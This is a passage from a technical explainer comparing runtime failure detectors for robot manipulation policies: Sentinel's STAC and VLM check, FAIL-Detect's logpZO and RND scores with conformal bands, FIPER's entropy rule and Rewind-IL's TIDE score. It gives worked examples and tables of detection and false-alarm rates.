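A running total also grows with time. A successful rollout can end as soon as the task is complete, while a failed one continues to the time limit and adds more distances. Some of STAC's detections may therefore reflect a long rollout more than an inconsistent plan. But rollout length can't be the whole explanation, because when the team summed the variance among the sampled chunks over the same Close Box rollouts, that score detected only 26% of failures, compared with STAC's 99%.

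### Plans that are consistent and wrong

In Cover Object, another simulated task, two arms pull a cloth over a box. When the box is farther away than in any demonstration, the policy tends to release the cloth too early. The motion is smooth, and each batch of chunks is consistent with the one before. STAC detected only 12% of failures in this task.

Agia and colleagues therefore separate erratic failures, in which the policy's plans conflict over time, from task progression failures, in which the plans stay consistent but don't complete the task. In a task progression failure, the robot might stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. Erratic failures need a fast alarm because the robot may knock something over. Detecting a task progression failure, such as leaving a cloth on the floor, can usually wait a few seconds.

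The boundary between them is less clear in practice, because a policy's sampled plans can disagree even when the robot looks steady. The PushT policy tends to fail by leaving the block on its target in the wrong orientation. This sounds like a failure of progress, but STAC detected most of these failures. It also detected 65% of failures in a version of Close Box set up to produce mainly failures of progress.

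### Asking a VLM about progress

Sentinel detects failures of progress by sending a VLM the video so far, at roughly one frame per second. The accompanying text describes the task in detail and gives the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot and a stalled one can look the same in a short video. The VLM writes questions about the motion of the robot and the objects, answers them, assesses whether the robot can still finish in time, and ends with "ok" or "failure". Its descriptions were more accurate when it wrote the questions itself than when the questions were supplied.

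The video is essential. With only the latest image in Close Box, GPT-4o classified every successful rollout as a failure, because the image didn't show that the lids had started open and the robots had closed them. With video, its false-alarm rate in the same test was 9%.

False alarm rates varied greatly between VLMs. In Cover Object, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of successful rollouts even with video, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 16%. In Close Box, the rates were 9% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude. Agia and colleagues used the better model for each task in their combined results, which makes those results somewhat optimistic. However, an engineer could avoid the worst choices without any failure data by trying each VLM on successful rollouts and counting the false alarms.

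For the Cover Object task, the researchers also gave Claude three different prompts and took a majority vote of its answers. One prompt was basic, one added a video of a successful rollout, and one added images of the finished task. Voting reduced false alarms from 16% to 7% and raised detections from 79% to 85%.

The VLM tends to raise alarms late. The team queried it twice per rollout, and most of its alarms came at the second query. With the three prompts in Cover Object, alarms came 12 seconds into the rollout on average. The task's time limit was about 13 seconds, so a simple timer would have caught the same failures only slightly later.

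The reported times also appear to exclude the VLM's response time, since the team ran the detectors on recorded rollouts. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, longer than an entire Cover Object rollout. These delays would matter less in a task lasting several minutes, where an answer could still save most of the remaining time.

### Results of the two detectors together

Sentinel stops the robot if either STAC or the VLM raises an alarm. Agia and colleagues considered weighting the two detectors differently, but choosing the weights would probably require examples of failure, and the chosen weights might work badly for other kinds of failure. Stopping on either alarm also lets each detector run at its own speed.

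In the physical test, Push Chair, a mobile robot with one arm pushed a chair under a table. The policy learned from 15 videos of people doing this, and it tends to fail when the chair rotates away from the gripper. The team tested the monitor on ten successful and ten failed rollouts. They do not state how many they tested it on in simulation.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate.

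| Test | STAC | VLM | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Close Box, mainly failures of progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Cover Object, mainly failures of progress | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Push Chair, physical robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The combination detected more failures than either part alone in every test. The gain was small where one detector was already strong. In the first Close Box test, adding the VLM caught the last 1% of failures but more than doubled the false-alarm rate. The VLM helped much more in the second, where STAC alone missed about a third of failures.

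The paper summarizes Sentinel as detecting over 97% of failures, but the rate was 88% in Cover Object. Sentinel caught all ten failures on the physical robot, but a monitor with a true detection rate of 74% would still do so about 5% of the time.

The strongest evidence for STAC comes from rollouts where the policy succeeded despite an unfamiliar scene. With unfamiliar box sizes, the Close Box policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%. Three other scores, which measured how unusual the observations were, raised false alarms in all the successful rollouts with these boxes, while STAC did so in 7%. At least in this task, examining the policy's plans let the monitor distinguish an unfamiliar scene from a failing robot.

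STAC's lead over other scores based on the policy's output was less clear. One alternative adds noise to the sampled chunks and measures how accurately the diffusion network can estimate that noise. It reached 94% accuracy on Close Box, compared with 96% for STAC. On PushT, where the policy can succeed in more ways, STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

### What the false-alarm limit covers

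The conformal limit applies to STAC alone. The VLM has no calibrated threshold, so nothing limits its false-alarm rate or that of the pair. In the worst case the two rates add up, as in the second Close Box test, where 3% and 11% gave 14%. In the other two simulated tests, both detectors raised false alarms on some of the same rollouts, so the combined rate was slightly below the sum.

The limit on false alarms also does not cover successful rollouts in unfamiliar conditions, because these differ from the calibration rollouts. STAC's observed false-alarm rate with unfamiliar box sizes was 7%, but a different change to the scene could produce a much higher rate. With familiar box sizes the rate was 6%, slightly over the target, which is possible because the guarantee holds only on average.

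Agia and colleagues also state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them. A STAC alarm comes only after the policy's plans have become inconsistent, and by the time the total crosses the threshold, an arm may have bent a lid. The VLM can flag a lack of progress only once it is visible in the video. Agia lists the same limits in the 2026 dissertation, which repeats these experiments with the VLMs of 2024. Newer models may well classify the videos more accurately, but they would still need calibration before anyone could state a false-alarm limit for the whole system.

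## FAIL-Detect and FIPER: measuring distance from successful runs

STAC compares a policy's plans with one another and needs a large batch of them at every prediction. FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute presented in June 2025, mostly uses the policy's input instead. It scores how far the current observation is from those in successful runs. A network first computes this score from the observation, sometimes together with the planned actions. The monitor then compares the score with a threshold that changes during the rollout.

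An engineer can change one stage without changing the other, so Xu and colleagues compared eight scores using the same kind of threshold, with STAC and its own threshold as a ninth method. The two strongest were logpZO, which they invented, and random network distillation, which they adapted from earlier work. Each observation is a list of numbers that combines image features with the robot's state over the last two time steps. The list has 274 entries in most of the simulated tasks and 6,732 in one of the physical ones.

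### logpZO: carrying an observation to noise

A flow-matching policy turns noise into actions. logpZO uses the same technique to turn observations into noise. During training, the program takes an observation O from a successful demonstration, draws a list of random numbers Z of the same length, and mixes the two:

O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture and s, and learns to output the direction from the observation to the noise, Z − O. At run time, the program starts from a new observation, follows the network's directions from s = 0 to s = 1, and ends at a point called Z_O. The score is the squared length of Z_O, the sum of its squared entries.

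The entries of Z come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the observation resembles the training data, Z_O should look like a typical draw from that distribution. The score is the squared length of Z_O, which averages 2 for typical draws of two numbers. An observation whose path ends at (0.6, −1.1) scores 0.36 + 1.21 = 1.57, close to that average. For an unfamiliar observation, the network's directions are unreliable, and the path might end at (3, −4), which scores 25. Huang and colleagues later applied a similar idea to camera frames in their surgical monitor.

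In practice, Xu and colleagues replace the path with a single step, Z_O = O + f(O, 0), where f is the network. At s = 0 the mixture is the observation itself and contains no information about Z. If training pairs each observation with fresh noise, as flow matching normally does, the best the network can output is the average of Z − O, which is −O. A perfectly trained network would therefore map every familiar observation to zero rather than to a typical noise sample. With this shortcut, the score then measures the size of the network's error, which tends to be larger for observations unlike those in training.

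### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) deliberately uses a network's error as the score. One network has random weights that never change. Another is trained to reproduce the first network's output on successful demonstrations, and the score is the squared distance between the two outputs. The random output is meaningless in itself, but it provides a target that the trained network is unlikely to match on inputs far from its training examples.

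If the random network outputs 0.80 for an ordinary view of the cup and the trained network outputs 0.79, the score is 0.0001. For a view of the cup lying on its side, the outputs might be −0.35 and 0.40, which gives a score of about 0.56. In FAIL-Detect, both networks receive the planned action chunk as well as the observation, so an odd plan in an ordinary scene can also raise the score.

Neither logpZO nor RND measures progress on the task, and a new lamp or poster can raise both scores. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

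### A threshold that changes over time

Scores often rise and fall in a regular pattern during successful runs, for example with a peak each time the gripper closes. A constant threshold has to be above the highest peak, so it can miss a smaller but abnormal rise when scores are normally low. FAIL-Detect instead uses a time-varying band. It splits the successful calibration rollouts into groups A and B and computes the mean score at each time step from group A. For each rollout in group B, it finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds that mean at any step. It then ranks these amounts, picks one by the usual conformal formula, and adds it to the mean at each step.

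In this invented example, the robot grasps an object at step 3 of four. With α = 0.2 and four rollouts in group B, k = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the program uses the largest excess.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of group A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | |
| Group B, rollout 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Group B, rollout 2 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
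| Group B, rollout 3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Group B, rollout 4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Threshold | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 | |

If the object slips after the grasp and the score at step 4 is 4.5, the monitor raises an alarm. A constant threshold set from the same four rollouts would be 5.9, so a score of 4.5 would not trigger an alarm.

The band can also be wider at moments when successful runs differ more. To do this, the program divides each excess by a factor s(t), which it computes from group A:

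D_j = max over t of (score_j(t) − mean(t)) / s(t)

threshold(t) = mean(t) + h · s(t)

where h is the k-th smallest D_j. With s = 2 at step 3 and s = 1 elsewhere, h falls to 0.7, and the thresholds become 1.7, 2.7, 6.4 and 2.7. The band is now looser during the grasp and tighter the rest of the time. (Xu and colleagues print the difference in D_j as mean minus score, which would pick out unusually low scores. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on a monitor with the same kind of band, has score minus mean, as an upper threshold requires.)

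D_j is one number per rollout, so the rank argument applies as before, and a new successful rollout stays below the whole threshold curve with probability at least 1 − α. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) explains that splitting the rollouts into two groups keeps the width of the band independent of the data that set its centre. If the same rollouts set both, each would shift the mean slightly towards itself, and a new rollout would tend to deviate from the mean more than they did.

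Only group B counts towards the minimum number of rollouts, so the band needs more data than a constant threshold. In simulation, Xu and colleagues had 747 to 989 successful runs per task for calibrating the flow-matching policies. On the physical robot, five of their eight bands had 12 to 18 rollouts in group B, fewer than the 19 that a 5% limit requires.

### When a run is slower than the calibration runs

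With a time-varying threshold, the monitor compares step 4 of a new rollout with step 4 of earlier ones, even if the robot is at a different stage of the task. Suppose the robot in the example pauses for one step and then does the task normally, with scores of 1.0, 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0. The grasp now falls on step 4, where the threshold is 2.9, so the monitor raises a false alarm. A delay can also hide a failure. If the robot is still moving toward the object at step 3 and drops something, raising the score to 4.5, the monitor misses the failure because the threshold at that step is high enough to allow for a grasp.

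*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) recommends a constant threshold for tasks that the policy can complete at different paces, for example when a robot grasps an object only at the second attempt. It also notes that the band exists only for time steps that enough calibration runs reached. An engineer can extend the band by repeating the last score of each finished run, but the monitor then compares a robot that is still working with robots that have stopped.

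The false-alarm limit still holds on average if slow runs are as common in calibration as in later use, but slow calibration runs widen the band. If the hesitant run above had been in group B, its excess of 3.0 at step 4 would have been the largest, raising the thresholds to 4.0, 5.0, 8.0 and 5.0. The monitor would then have missed the slip that scored 4.5.

### How FAIL-Detect compared with STAC

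Xu and colleagues used four simulated tasks from Robomimic, a public benchmark. In Square, an arm puts a square nut on a rod; in Can, it moves a drink can between bins; in Toolhang, it assembles a small frame; and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. For each task, the researchers ran a flow-matching policy 1,000 times in familiar conditions and 2,000 times with a simulated bump that moved a camera up by 10 cm partway through the run. They ran diffusion policies less often because these take longer to generate actions.

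The two-armed physical robot either folded a red towel twice or stood a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The unfamiliar conditions were a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it for the folding task, and the green cleaning towel for the spill task. In another test, a person pulled the red towel out of position after the first fold. Each test had 20 or 50 rollouts.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot when the best-performing score was picked for each test. These figures are optimistic because an engineer has to choose a score before seeing the results. logpZO would have been the safest choice, since it was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation (eight test conditions, each with two measures of accuracy). RND was among the top three in 10 and STAC in 9, so by this count the learned scores had only a modest lead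 in accuracy.

The difference in speed was much larger. Computing logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step in Square and 0.033 in Transport, while STAC took 1.45 seconds in both because the policy had to generate 256 chunks each time. Xu and colleagues found STAC too slow for their physical robot and left it out of those tests, although Agia and colleagues had called this computation time negligible. Xu and colleagues also left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so the comparison covers only half of that system.

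STAC's alarms also came late. The table gives average times, in time steps, in familiar conditions. The last column is for a version of STAC with a time-varying band.

| Task | Length of a successful run | STAC's alarm | STAC's alarm with a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Can | 116 | 384 | 306 |
| Transport | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Toolhang | 480 | 662 | 295 |

In all four tasks, the original STAC raised its alarms after the average successful run had ended. Much of the delay came from the constant threshold on a running total, since the alarms came earlier with the band in every test.

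With the band, weighted accuracy rose in five of the eight conditions and fell in three, including a drop from 0.72 to 0.46 in Transport with the bumped camera. Weighted accuracy averages the detection rate and the true negative rate. The formula as printed weights the detection rate by the policy's success rate, so if a policy succeeds 90% of the time, catching failures counts nine times as much as avoiding false alarms.

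### Alarms on almost every run

In simulation, thresholds from familiar conditions still worked after the camera bump. On the physical robot, most scores did worse when the thresholds came only from familiar conditions. In some tests the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every successful rollout (a true negative rate close to zero), which makes it useless to an operator even if it also catches every failure.

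Setting a separate threshold for each new condition helped. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds from 17 successful runs with the crumpled towel and 20 with the green one. The policy succeeded in under 60% of attempts with the crumpled towel, so collecting 17 successes takes about 29 attempts. Someone also has to notice that the scene has changed before the robot starts work.

Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes should perhaps count as failures because the robot was slow or jerky. That may be reasonable for a badly folded towel, but they define failure as not completing the task, so the alarms were false by their definition. Other scores can have this problem too. Agia notes that extending the conformal limit to unfamiliar conditions would require assumptions about those conditions or calibration on failures.

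### FIPER: requiring two warnings

Römer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed FIPER to reduce these false alarms. It raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans are scattered. A policy that can handle the green towel should still produce consistent plans, so FIPER should not raise an alarm.

For the observations, FIPER uses RND on the features that the policy computes from its images and the robot's state. These features were trained to help predict actions, so they tend to leave out irrelevant details such as a poster on the wall. When Römer and colleagues used RND on the raw images instead, it performed significantly worse. They trained the RND network on successful rollouts of the policy, 50 per task in simulation and 10 on physical robots.

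For the plans, the score is action-chunk entropy (ACE). The policy samples a batch of chunks from the current observation, and the program converts each into a series of gripper positions. For each future time step, it divides space into cells and counts how many of the sampled positions fall into each one. The entropy at that step is

E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of positions in cell c. The ACE score is the sum of E over all steps in the chunk. Treating the steps separately keeps the number of cells small, so the program needs fewer samples.

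Suppose the robot has to go around a block and the policy samples 32 chunks. The table shows how entropy depends on where the chunks place the gripper at one future time step.

| Sampled positions | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All 32 in one cell | 0 bits |
| 16 in a cell on the left, 16 in a cell on the right | 1 bit |
| 4 in each of 8 cells | 3 bits |

The second row has a large variance because the two routes are far apart, but its entropy is low because the plans cluster on those two routes. In the last row, the plans are spread over eight cells with no clear pattern, so the entropy is high even if the cells are adjacent. When the policy settles on the right-hand route, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, while STAC's distance rises.

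Entropy misses failures in which the policy consistently produces the same bad plan. If all 32 chunks in Sentinel's Cover Object task had the robot release the cloth too early in the same way, the entropy would be low and FIPER would not raise an alarm, no matter how unfamiliar the box's position was.

### Adding scores over a window

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent predictions, so a single unfamiliar frame has little effect but a long series raises the total. In tests with a window of one prediction, the monitors raised alarms on most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the rollout, as STAC does, made the alarms late.

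The main results use windows of 25 and 50 predictions, but a PushT rollout has at most 38 predictions and a Push Chair rollout at most 22. In those tasks, the window of 50 never filled, so it worked as a running total from the start of the rollout. But the threshold in these results changes over time, so the monitor compares the total with what successful runs had accumulated by the same point, which avoids the main cause of STAC's delay.

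### FIPER's false alarms and missed failures

Requiring both warnings preserves the conformal limit on false alarms. If the entropy score alone exceeds its threshold in at most 5% of successful rollouts, the two scores can't both exceed their thresholds in more than 5%. Accepting either warning would only guarantee a limit of 10%.

Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their main results don't have this guarantee. For those results, they used a simpler threshold, calculated separately for each time step, which allows many more false alarms over a whole rollout. They also trained the RND network on the same rollouts they used to set its threshold. A network tends to make smaller errors on its own training data, so this threshold is probably too low for new runs.

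The tests covered three simulated and two physical tasks, with many rollouts in altered conditions. In Sorting, a robot pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours, and in Stacking it must put at least one block in a target area. In Pretzel, a physical robot folds a rope into a pretzel shape. The data for PushT and Push Chair came from the Sentinel study. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

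| Task | FIPER | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 75% / 43% | 57% / 23% | 9% / 14% |
| Stacking | 84% / 38% | 48% / 10% | 35% / 4% |
| PushT | 98% / 56% | 17% / 7% | 49% / 7% |
| Pretzel | 100% / 30% | 54% / 24% | 69% / 36% |
| Push Chair | 100% / 7% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 25% |

FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. In the simulated tasks, FIPER caught far more failures but also raised many more false alarms. For each method, Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type that worked best on the test rollouts, using a measure that rewards early detection. That measure favours settings that raise alarms readily, and the selection used failure data.

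Requiring unfamiliar observations as well as high entropy did little to reduce false alarms in simulation. With entropy alone, the false-alarm rates were 46% in Sorting, 39% in Stacking and 57% in PushT, 1 to 3 percentage points higher than with both signals. The rate fell much more in Push Chair, from 40% to 7%, but that test had 20 rollouts, so a few runs account for most of the difference.

Römer and colleagues also compared FIPER's rule with one that raises an alarm on either warning. The figures below are averages over the five tasks, with alarm time given as a share of the maximum rollout length.

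| Warnings needed | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Separate at each step, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both | Time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either | Time-varying band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

With the constant threshold, accepting either warning caught 93% of failures and requiring both caught 59%. So in about a third of failures, at least one score crossed its threshold, but the two scores were never above their thresholds at the same time. With the band, the difference between accepting either warning and requiring both was 26 percentage points. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either warning when a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment, though with these thresholds more than half of successful runs would also set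 off an alarm.

The thresholds with a conformal guarantee also gave later alarms, at almost half the maximum rollout length instead of 30%. Even with these thresholds, the false alarm rates exceeded their targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the altered conditions in the tests. They describe FIPER as predicting failures before they happen, but they measure alarm times from the start of the rollout, which doesn't show how many alarms came before the robot's error.

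### A later test on larger policies

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these scores on vision-language-action models. They used OpenVLA and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, and π0.5 on VLABench, another simulated benchmark. They trained the detectors on some tasks and held out others. The table gives balanced accuracy on the training tasks, then on the held-out tasks.

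| Policy | logpZO | RND | STAC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| π0 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| π0.5 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.59 |

logpZO was clearly ahead of STAC with π0, but STAC did better with OpenVLA. The comparison was not quite even. Park and colleagues also gave logpZO and RND examples of failures, which FAIL-Detect does without. They had to adapt STAC for OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, and they drew only 10 samples per step for STAC and ACE because sampling from such large models is slow. They did not test FIPER's combination of two signals.

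On a physical arm running π0.5, logpZO's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, while RND's ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Park and colleagues' own detector, which is trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, scored between 0.91 and 0.97 in the same tests. In simulation, on tasks left out of training, it scored 0.83 with OpenVLA, 0.89 with π0 and 0.71 with π0.5, higher than any of the four scores in the table.

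## TIDE: detecting failure from a sudden change of plan

Rewind-IL, which Zheng and colleagues built mainly around ACT policies, detects failures with TIDE (Temporal Inter-chunk Discrepancy Estimate). TIDE compares each new chunk with the robot's plan from one time step earlier and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It needs neither a policy that can sample many chunks from one observation, as STAC and FIPER do, nor an extra network trained on successful demonstrations, as FAIL-Detect does.

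### Comparing a chunk with the plan before it

The policy in Rewind-IL predicts a new chunk at every time step, and temporal ensembling blends the chunks into one plan for the coming steps. The monitor lines up the newest chunk with the plan from one step earlier, so that it compares predictions for the same moments. TIDE is the mean squared difference between them:

TIDE = (1 / TD) · Σ (old plan − new chunk)²

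where T is the number of time steps they share, D is the number of values in one action, and the sum runs over all T × D values.

The invented example below has two joints and three shared steps. The entries are joint angles in degrees.

| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan held one step earlier | 10, 12, 14 | 40, 41, 42 | |
| New chunk in an ordinary step | 10, 12, 15 | 40, 42, 42 | 0.33 |
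| New chunk after a cup slips | 11, 9, 6 | 40, 38, 36 | 19.8 |

In the ordinary step, two of the six values differ by 1 degree, so TIDE is 2/6. After the slip, the differences are 1, 3, 8, 0, 3 and 6 degrees. Their squares add up to 119, so TIDE is 119/6, or about 19.8. The 8-degree difference accounts for more than half of the total because squaring gives large differences more weight.

Averaging can also hide a change. The robot's two arms each have six joints and a gripper, so each action has 14 values. If the new chunk differs only in opening one gripper, the other 13 values at each step contribute nothing, and the score may stay low even though the robot is about to drop something. The score also depends on the units of each value. Li and colleagues, who use a similar distance between chunks, first scale each value by the policy's own action statistics.

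The old plan changes slowly because it is a blend of earlier chunks. In the earlier example of temporal ensembling, two chunks put the gripper at 20 mm and the newest put it at 26 mm. When the 26 mm prediction first appears, it adds 6² = 36 to the sum. The blended plan then moves only to 21.1 mm, so if the next chunk also predicts 26 mm, that prediction still adds about 24. A lasting change of plan therefore keeps the score high for several steps, even if the change is harmless.

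TIDE takes about 0.04 milliseconds to compute because it uses only what the policy has already produced. However, it requires consecutive chunks to overlap. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks of eight actions, normally executes all eight before predicting again, so its chunks have no shared time steps to compare.

### Why the score should stay low on familiar states

Zheng and colleagues argue that TIDE stays small while the robot is in states that the demonstrations cover. They assume that the policy has two properties in those states. First, it is smooth (it satisfies a local Lipschitz condition), so the distance between its outputs for two observations is at most L times the distance between the observations. An observation here is a compact list of numbers, such as joint positions or the policy's internal features. Second, the policy has roughly a single mode, meaning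 one preferred way to continue.

If consecutive observations differ by at most ε, the old and new plans should then differ by at most about Lε. Squaring this gives

TIDE ≲ L²ε².

With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.04. If the observations change twice as fast, it rises to 0.16.

The argument has a gap because smoothness limits the difference between the first actions of the new and old chunks, while TIDE compares the new chunk's first action with the old chunk's second, which refers to the same moment. Consider a policy that ignores its cameras and always outputs joint angles of 10, 12 and 14 degrees. It is perfectly smooth, with L = 0, so the limit on TIDE is 0. But at the next time step, the old chunk puts the joint at 12 degrees and the new one puts it at 10. The chunks differ by 2 degrees at every time step they share, and TIDE is 4.

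The missing condition is that the policy's predictions for a given moment agree, no matter when it makes them. Accurate imitation would ensure this. If every predicted value is within δ of what a demonstrator would do at that moment, any two predictions for the same moment are within 2δ of each other, and TIDE is at most 4δ². Zheng and colleagues come close to stating this condition when they point out that temporal ensembling only makes sense if overlapping chunks normally agree. So the conclusion is plausible in familiar states if the policy is well trained. In practice, Rewind-IL never uses values for L or ε, because it sets the threshold from successful rollouts.

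### Sudden changes in successful runs

Smoothness is least likely to hold when one part of a task ends and the next begins. For example, the images just before and just after a gripper closes on a cup look much alike, but the right actions are quite different.

Smelova, Kazachkov and colleagues (2026), in *When Plans Change, Remember*, used these jumps to decide when a robot should store a camera frame. They wanted it to keep only the frames it would need later, such as one showing a coloured object that it must match after the object has gone. Disagreement between overlapping chunks tended to peak near the boundaries between phases of the task, so they trained classifiers to recognise these boundaries from nine measures of how the plan had changed and one of how the image had changed. On 19 simulated tasks with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the classifiers scored a boundary frame higher than an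 ordinary frame in 98% to 99.7% of possible pairs.

Those classifiers learned from labelled boundaries, on tasks with unusually distinct phases. Single measures did less well. For smaller policies trained from scratch, Smelova and colleagues report figures of about 69% to 94% for individual measures on tasks with clear phases. They also caution that prediction errors can cause large plan revisions, so a jump alone may mean either a new phase or a mistake.

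This could be a problem for TIDE, which measures the same kind of disagreement. If successful calibration rollouts contain such jumps, the threshold will be higher than most of them. The monitor will then miss failures that change the plan no more than an ordinary move from one subtask to the next.

The single-mode assumption matters most for policies that sample their chunks. In the earlier example of a robot going around a block, with −1 for the left side and +1 for the right, two successive samples on opposite sides differ by 2 and give a TIDE of 4, although both routes are good. STAC would give 0 if the two batches contained the same mix of routes. ACT doesn't sample, so it doesn't switch at random, but a slight change in the image can still make it switch routes abruptly. Zheng and colleagues accept that such a switch breaks their bound, but say it is rare within a single phase of a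 task. Their tasks mostly follow a fixed order of steps, so they are a weaker test of the single-mode assumption than PushT is.

Evidence from sampling policies suggests that comparing single chunks gives a useful but weak early warning. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a single-sample version of STAC on π0, π0.5 and GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia. During the first quarter of a rollout, failed rollouts scored higher than successful ones in an average of 69% of pairs across seven tests, with a range of 62% to 78%. Chance would give 50%.

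The paper that reports these tests also proposes its own detector, ActProbe. It uses almost the same formula as TIDE but compares the new chunk with the previous chunk instead of a blended plan. It passes the result, along with the size of the planned actions, to a small network trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. ActProbe was more accurate than TIDE, averaging 76% on the same seven tests, but training it requires collecting failures, which TIDE is meant to avoid.

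### Failures that leave the plan unchanged

The bound caps TIDE in familiar states, but it doesn't guarantee that TIDE will be high during a failure. Zheng and colleagues say only that outside the demonstrated states the policy *may* become much less smooth or switch to another mode. For example, if a policy stalls and keeps predicting the same position, TIDE stays near zero however long the robot stands still.

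TIDE detects sudden changes of plan, which fits poorly with Rewind-IL's stated motivation that policies often keep producing consistent actions after something has gone wrong. If a cup slips from the gripper and the policy's plan doesn't change, TIDE won't detect the failure. It can detect it if the plan jumps briefly as the cup slips, because a single frame above the threshold triggers an alarm. STAC might miss such a jump, because one large distance may not push its running total over the threshold.

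Zheng and colleagues suggest combining TIDE with other signals for cases where a policy's biases keep the discrepancy low. Sentinel's video check is one candidate, because it might detect an empty gripper.

### A threshold for frames

To calibrate TIDE, Zheng and colleagues collect ten successful rollouts per task and compute the score at every frame. They discard some frames at the start and end of each rollout, where the score can be unusually high, and pool the rest. They then compute a conformal threshold from the pooled scores with α = 0.001, so roughly one frame in 1,000 exceeds it.

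This rate applies to frames, whereas an operator cares about rollouts. The robot runs at 30 frames per second, so a 20-second rollout has 600 frames, and one frame above the threshold is enough to flag it. If each frame independently had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the share of successful rollouts with a false alarm would be

1 − 0.999^600 = 45%.

Scores from neighbouring frames are correlated because the camera image and the blended plan change little in a thirtieth of a second, so high scores tend to come in runs. A successful 600-frame rollout has 0.6 frames above the threshold on average, and the number of false alarms depends on how those frames are spread across rollouts.

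| How frames exceed the threshold | Successful rollouts with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a rollout | 60% |
| Independently | 45% |
| In runs of 20 consecutive frames | About 3% |
| All 600 frames of a rollout at once | 0.1% |

With the same per-frame false-alarm rate, a monitor could therefore give false alarms in very few rollouts or in so many that it is useless. TIDE's false-alarm rate averaged about 2% on the rollouts tested, but the calibration does not guarantee that rate.

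A threshold that very few frames exceed can still trigger alarms in a much larger share of rollouts. Ten calibration rollouts of 600 frames each give 6,000 scores, minus the discarded ones. With all 6,000, the conformal formula gives k = ⌈6,001 × 0.999⌉ = 5,995, which leaves five frames above the threshold. Those five frames come from at least one rollout and at most five, so between 10% and 50% of the successful rollouts used for calibration would have triggered an alarm.

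Even the share of frames above the threshold is not strictly guaranteed, because frames from the same rollout are not exchangeable. The 6,000 scores come from only ten separate attempts at the task. Li and colleagues missed their target rate when they calibrated a different score, the disagreement between actions predicted from reworded instructions. They pooled the scores from every prediction and aimed for 10% above the threshold. On new rollouts from other tasks in the same group, 15.6% were above it. With a threshold taken from a different group of tasks, 39% were above it.

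A guarantee for whole rollouts would require ranking the maximum scores from the ten calibration rollouts instead, and the limit could then be no lower than 1/11. ActProbe sets its threshold this way, with a default α of 0.15. TIDE would have to raise its threshold to the highest score in any calibration rollout, which would reduce false alarms but might cause it to miss more failures.

### Detection results

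In the current version of *Rewind-IL*, TIDE's balanced accuracy averages 0.95 over six tasks with ACT, compared with 0.78 for FAIL-Detect. The first version, from April 2026, had the same average for TIDE but 0.83 for FAIL-Detect. The table shows the first version's results for TIDE on each task. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Task | ACT | ACT with flow matching |
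|---|---|---|
| Cup and Box | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Pencil and Notebook | 100% / 0% | 100% / 7% |
| Box and Wrench | 100% / 7% | Not tested |
| Drawers and Hammer | 100% / 0% | Not tested |
| Toolbox and Knife | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Folding Towel | 50% / 8% | Not tested |

(The detection results list the first task as "Pick and Place", apparently another name for Cup and Box.)

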